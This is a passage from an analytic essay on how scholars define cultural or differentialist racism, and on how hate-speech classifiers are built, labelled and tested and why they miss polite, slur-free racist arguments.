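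### Too much culture to assimilate

The philosopher Linda Alcoff (2023), in *The Persistent Power of Cultural Racism*, defends the name that Stolcke rejects. She uses the historian Francisco Bethencourt's definition of racism, "prejudice concerning ethnic descent coupled with discriminatory action", which requires neither biology nor a theory of race. She takes the idea of cultural racism from Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anti-colonial writer, who argued in 1956 that racists had shifted their aim from the individual to "a certain form of existing".

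Alcoff treats the belief that a group cannot assimilate as a possible sign that somebody is thinking of it as a race. She separates this from the question of whether anyone should have to assimilate. She notes that many ancient and indigenous societies disliked foreign customs but still believed that an outsider could become one of them. In the United States, people have long regarded Asian and indigenous Americans as unassimilable, supposedly because they had too much culture, and it was too old and continuous to give up. This helps to explain how the writer of text C can call a culture "old and admirable" and use that as a reason to demand the removal of everyone born into it.

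She also holds that criticism of cultures remains legitimate. Criticism in a dialogue can even express respect, because the critic treats the other side as able to reason and answer back. She objects to a double standard. Her example comes from the philosopher Uma Narayan, who found that men in India and the United States kill their female partners at about the same rate. The killers use what is available, cooking oil in India and guns in the United States, but people usually blame culture only for the Indian killings.

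Alcoff's concept of cultural racism is broader than a detector for right-to-difference framing would need. She calls a society culturally racist if it welcomes individuals only after they have shed their culture, and she also finds cultural racism in who may own nuclear weapons and in what museums classify as art. She mainly criticizes the Western habit of ranking cultures by a supposedly universal standard, which the New Right also claims to oppose. But she disagrees with the New Right about what happens when cultures meet. Ethnopluralists see only losses, whereas she borrows the term "transculturation" from the Cuban anthropologist Fernando Ortiz, who held that contact changes every side and creates something new, though with real losses.

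### The objection from conceptual inflation

The sociologist Robert Miles warned that a word covering this much stops explaining anything. According to *Conceptual Inflation*, his 1989 book *Racism* established the term "conceptual inflation" in academic debate. Miles treated racism as an ideology. In *Beyond the ‘Race’ Concept*, he argues that race itself causes nothing, but that racialisation, the process in which people use the idea of race to interpret the presence and behaviour of others, does have effects. Racism supplies the criteria for this process. On this view, an annotator can call a text racist only if it relies on the idea of race, and hostility to immigration alone is not enough.

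In *Racism* (2002), the philosopher Lawrence Blum makes the related moral argument that people have overused the word "racism", which now hinders conversation about race. He would reserve it for antipathy towards a racial group and for treating one as inferior, and describe other wrongs more exactly, for example as racial ignorance or racial exclusion. Text C doesn't openly express antipathy or a belief in inferiority, but a reader using Blum's vocabulary could still condemn it as racial exclusion.

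People can evade a narrow definition of racism by changing their vocabulary. The Front National's 1990 training brochure shows that at least one party understood this. Miles saw dangers in both broad and narrow definitions, and the second edition of his book, written with Brown, has a chapter against conceptual deflation alongside the one against inflation. For moderators, the warning against inflation means that they should call a post racist only when a check finds specific features, not merely because they dislike it.

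### De Benoist's defence

De Benoist denies that the right to difference is racist. In their manifesto *The French New Right in the Year 2000* (1999), he and Charles Champetier define racism as the belief that some races are superior to others, that a person's worth follows entirely from their race, or that race is the central factor in history. They call all three beliefs false. They then distinguish two kinds of anti-racists. Universalists, in their view, respect people only by ignoring what makes them different, while differentialists like themselves value the differences and want "neither apartheid nor the melting pot".

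The manifesto's definition is too narrow even for old-fashioned racism. Text B demands removal on grounds of race and blood, but it does not rank the races, measure anybody's worth or offer a theory of history. B would therefore not be racist by this definition, although almost everyone would say that it is.

De Benoist's article *What Is Racism?*, from the same year, defines racism more broadly. He describes one kind that destroys difference in the name of sameness, and another that makes the Other so absolute that two groups can have nothing to do with each other. He thinks both arise when people feel their identities dissolving, not from a fear of difference. The second kind comes close to what Taguieff means by differentialist racism, and it would cover text C.

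The manifesto contains a further argument against C. De Benoist and Champetier write that "the right to difference cannot be used to exclude others who are different". They want to restrict new immigration, which they consider harmful to both migrants and hosts, but they call it illusory to expect the immigrants already in France to leave en masse, and they propose public recognition for immigrant communities. Bar-On may be right that such positions disguise neo-fascism. But a reader who has only the manifesto will find a policy that differs from C's on whether immigrants may stay, which is the point that matters most to them.

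### Four criteria

These disputes yield four features that an annotator could look for:

- *Descent*: the author treats people as members of a culture because of their ancestry. This comes from Taguieff and from Bethencourt's definition.
- *No route in*: nothing that outsiders or their children do would make them belong. This is Alcoff's indicator and Zenner's test.
- *Harm by presence*: the author blames damage on the fact that a group is there, and not on anything its members do or on a shortage of homes or jobs.
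- *Loss of existing rights*: the author wants to remove or exclude people who already have a right to live in the country. This adapts Balibar's internal exclusion.

Each of them, used alone, also fits innocent cases. France's 1889 nationality code made descent from a French father the main route to nationality, as many countries' laws still do, but it also gave nationality to children born in France to foreigners. A seasonal work visa may offer no route to citizenship, whatever the worker's ancestry. Brazil keeps outsiders away from isolated peoples in the Amazon partly because ordinary infections could kill them, so the mere presence of strangers there really is dangerous. A state that deports a long-settled resident for a serious crime takes away an existing right because of something that person did.

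A text is more telling when it both ties culture to descent and gives outsiders no way to join, because culture then works like race. If it demands exclusion or separation on that basis, it is a strong candidate for differentialist racism. The usual justification is that the group's presence does harm. The demand is graver if people would lose existing rights, but a text can be racist in this way without that. For example, "admit no more [group], because even their great-grandchildren would be foreigners here" threatens nobody's existing rights but still treats foreignness as hereditary.

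Writers seldom state these features openly, so annotators have to be allowed to infer them from the demand. In text C, for example, they can infer from "including those who were born here" that the writer defines the group by descent and leaves its members no way to belong.

### The hard cases

Claims to indigenous land and language share much of their vocabulary with ethnopluralism. In 2007 the UN General Assembly recognised the rights of indigenous peoples to their traditional lands and to protection from forced assimilation. An indigenous nation that forbids outsiders to buy its land excludes people, often by descent. But it usually argues that the land was taken from it, not that outsiders are incapable of learning its ways, and the outsiders keep their citizenship and can live elsewhere in the country. Requests for minority-language schools, like text D, meet none of the criteria.

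Membership rules are harder to judge. Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, an indigenous nation in New Mexico, and married a Navajo man. A 1939 Pueblo rule granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders but not to those of women who did. Her children grew up in the community and spoke its language, yet they couldn't vote in its elections and had no right to stay after her death. In 1978 the US Supreme Court left the rule in place, ruling that federal courts lacked the power to hear the suit. The rule bases membership on descent, gives those it excludes no other way to join, and shuts out people who fully share the culture. Its defenders can point to the community's small size, its history of dispossession, and the children's rights as American citizens. Readers who agree with Balibar that unequal power matters will find this defense persuasive, but the four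 criteria don't include power.

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka gives a liberal argument for group rights in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He argues that people need a culture of their own because it provides the options among which they choose how to live. A minority may therefore need language rights, self-government or control over land to protect itself from the majority's decisions. Kymlicka calls these "external protections" and contrasts them with "internal restrictions", which limit the freedom of a group's own members and which he thinks liberals should generally reject. He agrees with ethnopluralists that cultures are worth preserving, but rejects their premise that people belong to a culture by descent. He wants national groups to admit anyone willing to learn their language and history.

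In "Immigration: The Case for Limits" (2005) and later work, the British philosopher David Miller defends immigration control partly on cultural grounds. He argues that citizens have a legitimate interest in how their public culture develops, and that the number and pace of arrivals affect it. But he opposes selecting immigrants by race, and he thinks that those who settle should be able to become citizens. His argument meets at most part of one criterion, harm by presence. A critic could reply that a government might still use "culture" to select by origin. That would be a reason to examine which immigrants a speaker objects to, as Fitzpatrick did with Thatcher, but it wouldn't make Miller's argument racist.

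Criticism of a religious practice concerns something people do and could stop doing. "Parliament should ban slaughter without stunning, whoever carries it out" meets none of the criteria, even though the ban would fall mainly on Jews and Muslims. "People from that religion will never respect our laws, and nor will their children" treats religion as something inherited. A statement such as "Islam is incompatible with democracy" is ambiguous. Its author may mean doctrines that a believer can reinterpret or leave, or may assume that everyone with a Muslim surname inherits them. Narayan's comparison helps if the author has written enough to show whether they explain similar conduct among the majority in the same way.

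A minority may also want separation for itself. In the 1920s the Jamaican activist Marcus Garvey urged people of African descent in the Americas to build a nation in Africa. He preached racial purity, and in 1922 he met a leader of the Ku Klux Klan. His goal resembles that of the leaflet praising African civilisation and asking Africans to leave Europe, but he was inviting his own people, who could refuse. Scholars opposed to racism have also criticised this kind of politics. *The Persistent Power of Cultural Racism* endorses the sociologist Paul Gilroy's concern that cultural nationalism pressures members of minorities to conform and leads some to oppose interracial adoption. If somebody reposts Garvey's words without his name, a moderator may be unable to tell whether the post is inviting people of African descent to leave or demanding that they do.

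| Case | Descent | No route in | Harm by presence | Loss of existing rights | Differentialist racism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text C | Implied | Implied | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indigenous land claims | Often | Varies | Rarely | Rarely | Usually not |
| Santa Clara membership rule | Yes | Yes | No | In part | Disputed |
| Kymlicka's group rights | No | No | No | No | No |
| Miller's immigration control | No | No | In part | No | No |
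| Ban on a religious practice for everyone | No | No | No | No | No |
| Garvey's separatism | Yes | Yes | In part | No, if voluntary | Disputed |
| Thatcher's "swamped" statement | Implied by the groups named | Unstated | Yes | No | Disputed |
| *The French New Right in the Year 2000* | In part | Unclear | Yes | No | Disputed |

These cases are disputed for different reasons. Thatcher's statement is disputed because it is unclear whether she thought the newcomers' children could become British, and more of her own words might settle that. With the Santa Clara rule and Garvey's campaign, people disagree on principle about whether a minority with little power may draw boundaries that would be racist if a state drew them. The manifesto doesn't make clear whether a child of immigrants who wants no part in an ancestral community could simply be French.

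The table leaves out a dispute about the criteria themselves. A government that accepts anyone who gives up their language, dress and customs offers a route in, so it would pass. Alcoff would object that this still treats one culture as the standard for everybody. French anti-racists argued over a similar question in the 1980s. They first defended immigrants' right to difference, but from the middle of the decade many returned to the republican ideal of integration through shared citizenship. An annotator who applies the four criteria takes no side in that argument and won't mark some texts that Alcoff would call racist.

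## What do hate-speech classifiers learn from their training data?

The four criteria can influence a classifier only if someone collects posts like text C and annotators apply the criteria to them. To build a classifier, engineers usually gather posts from a platform, select some for annotators to label, and run a training program that adjusts the classifier until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. If the selection leaves out polite racism, the training program cannot correct the omission.

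### Lists of racist words

Some early systems relied on a dictionary that researchers compiled by hand. Tulkens, Hilte and colleagues (2016), in *A Dictionary-based Approach to Racism Detection in Dutch Social Media*, took comments from the Facebook pages of two Belgian organisations, one anti-Islamic and one right-wing, and picked out words that seemed typical of racist talk. They sorted the words into categories such as skin colour, religion, culture, migration, crime and disease. Several categories had both a list of insults and a list of neutral words like "Moroccan", because people who constantly mention nationality may be dividing "us" from "them". A classifier trained on about 5,400 labelled comments then used the share of a comment's words in each category to judge whether the comment was racist.

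On new comments from the same two pages, the best version found fewer than half of the racist comments (recall 0.43), and about half of the comments it flagged were not racist (precision 0.49). The team then used software to find words similar to those already in the dictionary. After they removed the obvious mistakes, the dictionary had grown from 1,055 entries to 3,532, but the gain in performance was not statistically significant. They also pointed out that a dictionary takes no account of context, so it would count a sentence about a brother who hated "the North African brown rice and lentils" as racist.

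### Collecting posts by keyword

Researchers later moved to classifiers that learn from whole posts, but most still used word lists to find those posts because abuse is rare in random samples. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, so an annotator who reads 10,000 random tweets might find as few as ten abusive ones.

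Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, started with Hatebase, an online list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. They found Twitter users who had used these terms, downloaded their tweets, and randomly sampled about 25,000 that contained a listed term. At least three crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hate speech, merely offensive, or neither. A majority chose hate speech for only 5% of the tweets, partly because the list included words like "bird" and "charlie".

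The resulting classifier found 61% of the hateful tweets. Those with the highest scores tended to contain several racist or homophobic slurs. The hateful tweets it labelled "neither" mostly contained no slurs or swearwords. In one, a user wrote that anyone who was not an Anglo-Saxon Protestant had no right to be alive in the United States. Davidson and colleagues concluded that researchers needed hateful training examples that did not depend on particular keywords.

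Text C could have entered that dataset only if it happened to contain a listed term. Leaving out posts without listed terms also affects the test results, because researchers usually set aside part of the same collection for testing. Suppose a platform has 1,000 racist posts, of which 300 contain a listed slur. A keyword search finds only those 300. If the classifier catches 90% of posts like these and none of the other 700, its published recall will be 90%, but its recall on the platform will be 27%.

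Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, searched Twitter for 17 terms, only one of which was a racial slur. The others included "immigrant", "islam terrorism", "race card" and the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist comments. Waseem and Hovy labelled 16,914 tweets using eleven criteria, several of which require no abusive words, such as negatively stereotyping a minority or defending xenophobia. An annotator could reasonably have marked text C as racist under the xenophobia criterion. But C contains none of the 17 search terms, so no annotator would have seen it.

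Keyword collection is still common. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate-speech datasets and found that 73 had used it, more than any other method. For *MexHat* (2026), a dataset of Mexican Spanish videos, researchers began with two lists of search terms, one of them from Hatebase, and then added videos from channels and playlists they had chosen by hand. Combining datasets doesn't remove the emphasis on abusive words. Chapagain (2025), in *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers*, used a collection that merges 36 datasets into 1.2 million comments, about a fifth of them hateful, and found slurs and swearwords among the most frequent words in the hateful comments.

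### How much of a score comes from the sample

Searching for posts by topic brings in more racism without slurs. In six datasets, Wiegand and colleagues measured the share of abusive posts that contained at least one word from a lexicon of abusive terms. The share was 65% to 77% in the three datasets whose creators had started from a random sample and then added extra abusive posts, and 33% to 51% in the three whose creators had chosen topics or search terms likely to attract abuse.

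Posts without abusive words were harder to classify in most of the datasets, as expected. In the Waseem and Hovy data, however, a simple classifier reached an F1 score of 80.5 even though more than half of the abusive tweets contained no word from the lexicon. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, averaged here over the abusive and harmless classes and scaled from 0 to 100.

Wiegand and colleagues traced the high score to how the tweets were collected. Many of the sexist tweets were about women as football commentators, so "football", "sport" and "commentator" appeared almost only in abusive tweets, and the classifier treated these words as signs of abuse. When the team ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport, it flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. The team then retrained the classifier without the misleading words, and also tested the original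 classifier on the other five datasets.

| Classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data | F1 |
|---|---|
| Tested on the same dataset, all words kept | 80.5 |
| Same dataset, 17 search terms removed | 76.3 |
| Same dataset, 25 topic words removed | 74.7 |
| Tested on five other datasets | 53.0 to 61.7 |

The 25 topic words made up about 0.2% of the vocabulary, and Wiegand and colleagues expected there were many other misleading words. The lower scores on other datasets are harder to interpret because those datasets also came from different platforms and had different labelling rules.

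One account, which posted about Islam, wrote 99% of the racist tweets. Waseem and Hovy's own classifier used short strings of letters, and nearly all the strings it relied on most to identify racism were fragments of "Islam" and "Muslim". A classifier trained on these tweets may learn to recognise the subject one person posted about but learn little about racism in general.

Anyone collecting ethnopluralist texts would have the same problem. If a team searched for "remigration" and found mostly Identitarian posts, the classifier could learn to treat the word itself as a sign of racism. It would then flag posts by journalists who report on remigration and by critics who quote its supporters, as the writer of text F does. To prevent this, the team would have to add many harmless posts containing the same word, as Wiegand and colleagues recommend for the football tweets.

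Some researchers now avoid using keywords to collect training data. For *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian dataset, researchers ran an existing classifier over a pool of tweets and, for each year from 2013 to 2022, drew 50 at random from every tenth of the score range. A hateful tweet that the old classifier had scored at only 0.05 could still reach an annotator. Another possible source is the Maltese newspaper archive that Assimakopoulos and colleagues obtained, which includes about 380,000 reader comments that moderators had deleted. Those comments were not selected by search terms, but a classifier trained on them can learn only about the kinds of racism that the moderators recognised.

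### A model with two word weights

A very small classifier, for example, might have a base value and a weight for each word. To score a post, it adds the weights of the post's words to the base value to get a sum *s*, then converts the sum into a probability of hate with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and higher sums give higher probabilities. During training, the program raises the weights of words in hateful posts that scored too low and lowers the weights of words in harmless posts that scored too high.

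Suppose training on a keyword sample produces a base value of −2, a weight of +3 for the slur in text A, a weight of −0.5 for "culture" and a weight of zero for every other word. The weight for "culture" is negative because the word appeared mainly in harmless posts, perhaps about food or museums. These numbers are invented, but many early classifiers used the same formula with thousands of weights.

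| Text | Sum | Probability of hate |
|---|---|---|
| A, abusive | −2 + 3 = 1 | 0.73 |
| B, biological | −2 | 0.12 |
| C, cultural difference | −2 − 0.5 = −2.5 | 0.08 |
| D, a minority's request | −2 | 0.12 |
| E, housing | −2 | 0.12 |
| F, a critic | −2 | 0.12 |

C gets the lowest score of the six, below the request for minority-language schools, so any threshold low enough to flag it would flag all the others too. An engineer could raise the weight of "culture" to +3, which would give C the same score as A, but an advertisement for a festival of Breton culture would then also score 0.73. Adding weights for short phrases helps a little, but a positive weight for "go home", for instance, would also raise the score of a message from a commuter who can't wait to go home. C is racist because of how its parts fit together, and a sum of separate weights can't represent that.

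### Reading words in context

Most newer classifiers are transformers, neural networks that process each word together with the words around it. BERT, a widely used example, was first trained to fill in missing words in a huge collection of ordinary text. It represents each word as a list of numbers. In every layer, it recalculates each word's numbers by mixing in those of the other words, giving more weight to the words that matter most for interpreting it. The "home" in text C therefore gets different numbers from the "home" in "home cooking". Engineers then fine-tune the network by continuing its training on labelled posts. Like the small model, the network's last step converts a weighted sum into a probability, but it adds up numbers that describe words in context.

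A transformer can therefore represent the combination of "go home" and "including those who were born here" that matters in C. It may also connect "repatriate" with "send back", because the two appear in similar sentences in ordinary text. Whether it uses these patterns to detect racism depends on the labelled posts. If slurs are enough to separate hateful from harmless posts in the training data, the transformer can reduce its errors without relying on the combination of phrases. If annotators labelled posts like C harmless, training teaches the transformer to give such posts low scores.

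*UNMASK* (2026) measured how much two fine-tuned transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, depended on certain kinds of words in a large set of public comments. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered the estimated probability that a comment was toxic by about 66 percentage points on average. Removing terms related to race or white supremacy, including "black" and "white", lowered it by about 49 points. Relying on insults isn't necessarily a fault, since they are reasonable evidence of toxicity. Relying on terms related to race is more worrying, because people also use them to discuss racism or describe themselves. Text C contains no derogatory words or terms related to race or white supremacy.

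### Who decides what a post means

Annotators usually see a post without the author's other posts or the conversation around it. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, studied hostility to immigrants in comments on the TikTok accounts of German political parties. Six German-speaking annotators read the comments without the videos. One comment said that "we" take people as they are, not as they should be, followed by the word *Leitkultur* and an emoji that suggested sarcasm. *Leitkultur*, or "guiding culture", is a politically loaded term for the culture to which immigrants should assimilate. The commenter could have been mocking either that idea or the tolerant sentence before it. Classifiers trained on three sets of labels all chose the reading that the annotators had rejected, with about 90% confidence.

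Annotators' instructions also affect the labels. In a pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked annotators for a single verdict on each comment, and agreement was very low (kappa 0.175). They then asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed them negatively, through hostility, stereotypes, "deportation rhetoric" or blame for social problems. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar measure, and most remaining disputes were about the second question. Text C would be difficult for these annotators because it calls for removal, which is deportation rhetoric, but portrays the group as admirable.

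C would get different labels under other definitions. Davidson and colleagues defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred or is meant to humiliate or insult, a definition C does not meet. Tulkens and colleagues counted only negative statements as racist, although they knew of van Dijk's broader view that even praise can be racist if it sets "them" apart from "us". Under Waseem and Hovy's criteria, C would probably be racist. A developer who merges such datasets may therefore train a classifier on contradictory labels for the same kind of statement. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 23 of the 135 datasets came with no definition.

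Even with a shared definition, annotators may disagree about right-to-difference arguments in particular. The third annotator on the Dutch project regularly marked ideological statements about immigration as racist when the other two did not, including a comment warning that letting everyone in would mean "the end of European civilization". The third annotator's label counted towards the training data only when the other two disagreed with each other, so a comment like this would have been labelled harmless.

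Disagreements of this kind partly follow from annotators' own beliefs. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five of the posts were hostile to Black people but contained no slurs or swearwords, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Participants whose questionnaire answers showed stronger denial of racial inequality or resentment of minorities rated these five posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. These beliefs account for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. The raters' race mattered much less. Black participants found the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in their ratings of how racist the posts were.

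A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, found the same tendency. Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the ratings of people with more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people with fewer (0.17), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. None of the 15 posts in the first study made an ethnopluralist argument. The researchers asked for personal opinions without giving a definition, and stricter instructions might reduce the influence of raters' beliefs. Buyers of a dataset can seldom check for this influence, because only three of the 135 datasets in the 2025 survey reported their annotators' political leanings.

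Most projects reduce several annotators' opinions to one label, often by majority vote, which can hide a minority view. Suppose that each annotator has a 20% chance of recognising posts like C as racist. With three annotators per post, at least two will recognise the racism only about 10% of the time. The other 90% of such posts become training examples of harmless speech, with no record of any objection.

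In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A BERT classifier trained on the majority labels matched them on 80% of the test posts where the annotators agreed, but on only 58% of those where they disagreed. Some drop is unavoidable, because the label on a disputed post reflects only a two-to-one vote or a three-way tie that someone had to settle. But the classifier often assigned high confidence to its wrong answers. Training it on the proportion of votes for each label, or modelling each annotator separately, did not make it more accurate on disputed posts.

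Muhumuza and colleagues focus on disputes over whether a post is hateful or offensive, which make up 43% of the disputes in their test data. In the other 57%, at least one person called the post normal. Text C would more likely cause the second kind of dispute, because a reader who doesn't find it hateful has little reason to find it offensive.

Language models now do some of the labelling. Hakimi and colleagues used one to pick out about 26,000 comments on immigration by topic rather than by keyword, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 label them for $28. Human labels for 3,800 comments cost $316. On three of the four networks they tested, the larger, cheaper set produced the better classifier, measured against human judgements. Cheap labels make it practical to cover a whole discussion, including polite posts. But the language models marked comments about border control as hostile 45 to 63 percentage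 points more often than people did. The classifiers trained on their labels were also more confident in their mistakes, so a platform that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would catch fewer of them.

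## How well do classifiers find hate that contains no slurs?

Since 2020, researchers have built several tests to measure how often classifiers miss hate that contains no slurs. The results apply to text C only as far as the test items resemble it, and most items share only its lack of abusive words. C also praises the group it targets, builds its argument over three sentences, and calls for people to leave the country they were born in.

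### Sentences written as tests

Software engineers often test a program on small inputs for which they know the correct output. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied this method to hate-speech classifiers in *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 3,728 short English sentences for 29 tests. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones. The team produced most of the sentences by inserting the names of seven groups, including immigrants, Muslims and Black people, into templates.

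In the winter of 2020–21, the team tried two BERT classifiers and two commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja. One BERT classifier was trained on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had collected, and the other on a larger Twitter dataset. The table shows the percentage of sentences each classifier labelled correctly in five of the tests.

| Test | Correct response | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, larger dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
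|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open dehumanisation | Flag | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
| Implicit derogation | Flag | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Threat phrased as what "should" happen | Flag | 91.4 | 83.6 | 100.0 | 2.1 |
| Positive statement about a group | Leave | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Leave | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

All four classifiers did worse on implicit derogation than on open dehumanisation. But the implicit sentences are one-line expressions of contempt, such as a remark that a group belongs among zoo animals, whereas C expresses none. C's demand is closer to the third test, which includes calls to get rid of a group. Perspective caught all of these calls, but they are much blunter than "go home".

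Perspective also flagged 46% of the positive statements, including simple declarations of love for a group. It seems to have reacted to the group's name, so it might have flagged C for the same reason it flagged those compliments. Text F, the critic's post, resembles the sentences in the last test, 84% of which Perspective wrongly flagged. But those sentences quote open insults, and F quotes a polite demand, so Perspective would probably have been less likely to flag it.

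Röttger and colleagues deliberately left out disputed material. Five annotators judged every sentence, and the team dropped any sentence on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with everything else from the same template. The remaining sentences therefore have unusually reliable labels, with a kappa of 0.93. C would have been very unlikely to qualify, because annotators with different definitions of racism would disagree about it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends broadly the same tests to ten languages and still requires harmless items to be unambiguously harmless.

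### Tweets by organised hate groups

For *Latent Hatred* (2021), ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues collected tweets from 2015 to 2017 by prominent American hate groups, including white nationalist, anti-Muslim and anti-immigrant organisations. They kept tweets that contained words typical of each ideology, then removed those that an existing classifier rated offensive or that contained a listed slur or swearword. Crowdworkers marked the rest as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hateful.

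Three trained annotators sorted the implicit tweets into six categories, reaching a kappa of about 0.6. Crowdworkers who had tried the same task agreed less than 30% of the time. Three categories were rare, so the team looked for more examples of them. The last column shows how often the team's best classifier, a version of BERT, mistook hateful test tweets for harmless ones.

| Category | What it covers | Tweets before and after the search | Missed |
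|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Minorities are privileged and the majority is the real victim of racism | 1,455 / 1,538 | 29.6% |
| Incitement to violence | Displays of the in-group's unity and power; praise for hate groups and their ideologies | 1,176 / 1,269 | 36.3% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Links between a group and crime or terrorism; Holocaust denial | 1,032 / 1,133 | 23.3% |
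| Inferiority language | One group is worth less than another | 241 / 863 | 12.3% |
| Irony | Sarcasm, humour and satire that demean a group | 134 / 797 | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | Threats of harm, including the loss of rights and opportunities | 57 / 666 | 5.5% |

White grievance is closely related to retorsion, because it turns the charge of racism against minorities and their defenders. The claim that Europeans alone are denied the right to preserve their culture would fit the category well. Text C would not, because it treats both peoples as equally threatened and doesn't complain of injustice.

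C fits better under threats and intimidation, where ElSherief and colleagues include violations of rights, such as a demand to end all non-white immigration. The classifier missed only 5.5% of this category, but the original sample contained just 57 such tweets. The team found the rest partly by using an earlier version of its classifier to pick likely candidates, and partly by borrowing posts from other datasets. It acknowledged that candidates chosen by a classifier may be easier to classify, and that borrowed posts may contain giveaways. The three categories enlarged in this way also have the three lowest miss rates, so 5.5% is probably too low an estimate for tweets like the original 57, and even more so for C.

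The team also examined 100 hateful tweets the classifier had missed. In 19, the hateful meaning came from how statements were connected, as when a writer says he likes a man "and he's white", implying that he likes him because he is white. C works similarly, because the reader has to connect the praise, the prediction of conflict and the demand. Another 15 tweets used coded symbols. The classifier also tended to mislabel any discussion of diversity as white grievance.

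The best classifier scored an F1 of 70.4 at separating implicit hate from harmless tweets. Perspective, which was not trained on these tweets, scored 55.2.

Newer systems have improved on this only slightly. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports an F1 of 72 for a classifier given only the tweet and 75 for one also given background information written by a language model. A language model asked to classify the tweets directly scored 70. When asked for the category of hate, it did about as well as the trained classifier on white grievance (60 against 61), but scored only 8 on incitement and 11 on threats. The unusual definitions may explain part of this. Few people would call a boast about white unity "incitement to violence", so a model that applies the ordinary meaning of the phrase will give answers that differ from the labels.

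*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on what appears to be the same dataset. GPT-4, shown five examples, classified 64.5% of the tweets correctly. The paper's own system, which uses GPT-4 for the harder comments, reached 69.6% accuracy and an F1 of 71.5. Another system, in which language models debate whether parts of a comment are hateful, had lower accuracy but a higher F1 of 74.0. The scores don't form a precise trend, because these systems learned from far fewer labelled tweets than the 2021 classifier did and the papers don't all calculate F1 the same way.

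Disputed labels probably lower the scores, since all three crowdworkers agreed on only 45.6% of the original tweets. GPT-4 is also old by 2026 standards, and stronger models may do better.

### Why praise is missing from the tests

Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2022), in *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach*, argued that implicit abuse is too varied to tackle all at once, so they studied only short negative statements about a group. They searched Twitter for sentences in which "Jews", "Muslims", "women" or a term for gay people came before a negative verb. Five crowdworkers judged each of the 2,221 English and 970 German sentences. Because every sentence is negative, a classifier has to distinguish an accusation that Muslims terrorise the world from the statement that Muslims despise terrorism, which it can't do by detecting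 a negative tone alone.

The researchers built a classifier from three questions about a sentence:

- Does it make a general claim about the group, or report a single event?
- Does it present the group as committing a crime or a moral wrong?
- Does it give the group an attitude opposite to the expected one, such as a dislike of peace?

The program flags a sentence that makes a general claim if the answer to either of the other questions is yes. It scored an F1 of 71.9 on the English sentences, compared with 62.2 for Perspective and 62.9 for a transformer trained on the *Latent Hatred* tweets. A single crowdworker, measured against the majority, scored 81.8, so the task was difficult even for people.

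The restriction to negative statements excludes right-to-difference texts that praise the other culture. Wiegand and colleagues justified it by checking 200 implicitly abusive posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of online posts that annotators labelled for the stereotypes they imply. None of the 200 was positive or neutral in tone. If the sample was random, such posts probably make up no more than about 1.5% of the corpus. But ElSherief and colleagues report that 31% of the corpus's posts are questions that set up a mean joke. A collection with that many jokes is a poor guide to how ethnopluralists write, and a search for negative verbs would miss C's opening praise.

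The three questions wouldn't catch C either. C makes a general claim but doesn't attribute any wrongdoing or strange attitudes to the group, so the program would probably label it harmless. It would probably label text B harmless too, because B accuses nobody. The questions identify accusations, so they miss texts like B and C that exclude people for what they are.

The German results suggest that a narrow, carefully balanced collection can be useful. A multilingual transformer trained only on the English sentences scored 80.9 on the German ones, while the better classifier trained on existing German datasets scored 63.9. A similar collection of right-to-difference arguments in one language might therefore help with other languages.

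Other researchers had already recognised that praise can be hostile. In *A Just and Comprehensive Strategy for Using NLP to Address Online Abuse* (2019), Jurgens, Hemphill and Chandrasekharan listed "benevolent stereotyping" among the subtle kinds of abuse that only a handful of detection methods addressed. Their example was a method for detecting benevolent sexism, which flatters women while assigning them a limited role.

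Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to write the statements in *ToxiGen*. The dataset has 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half intended as toxic and half as harmless. About 98% of them contain no swearwords or slurs. The researchers showed the model either toxic or harmless examples about one group, and it produced more in the same style. Some of the toxic examples came from hate forums. The researchers also asked annotators directly whether a statement expressed a positive stereotype.

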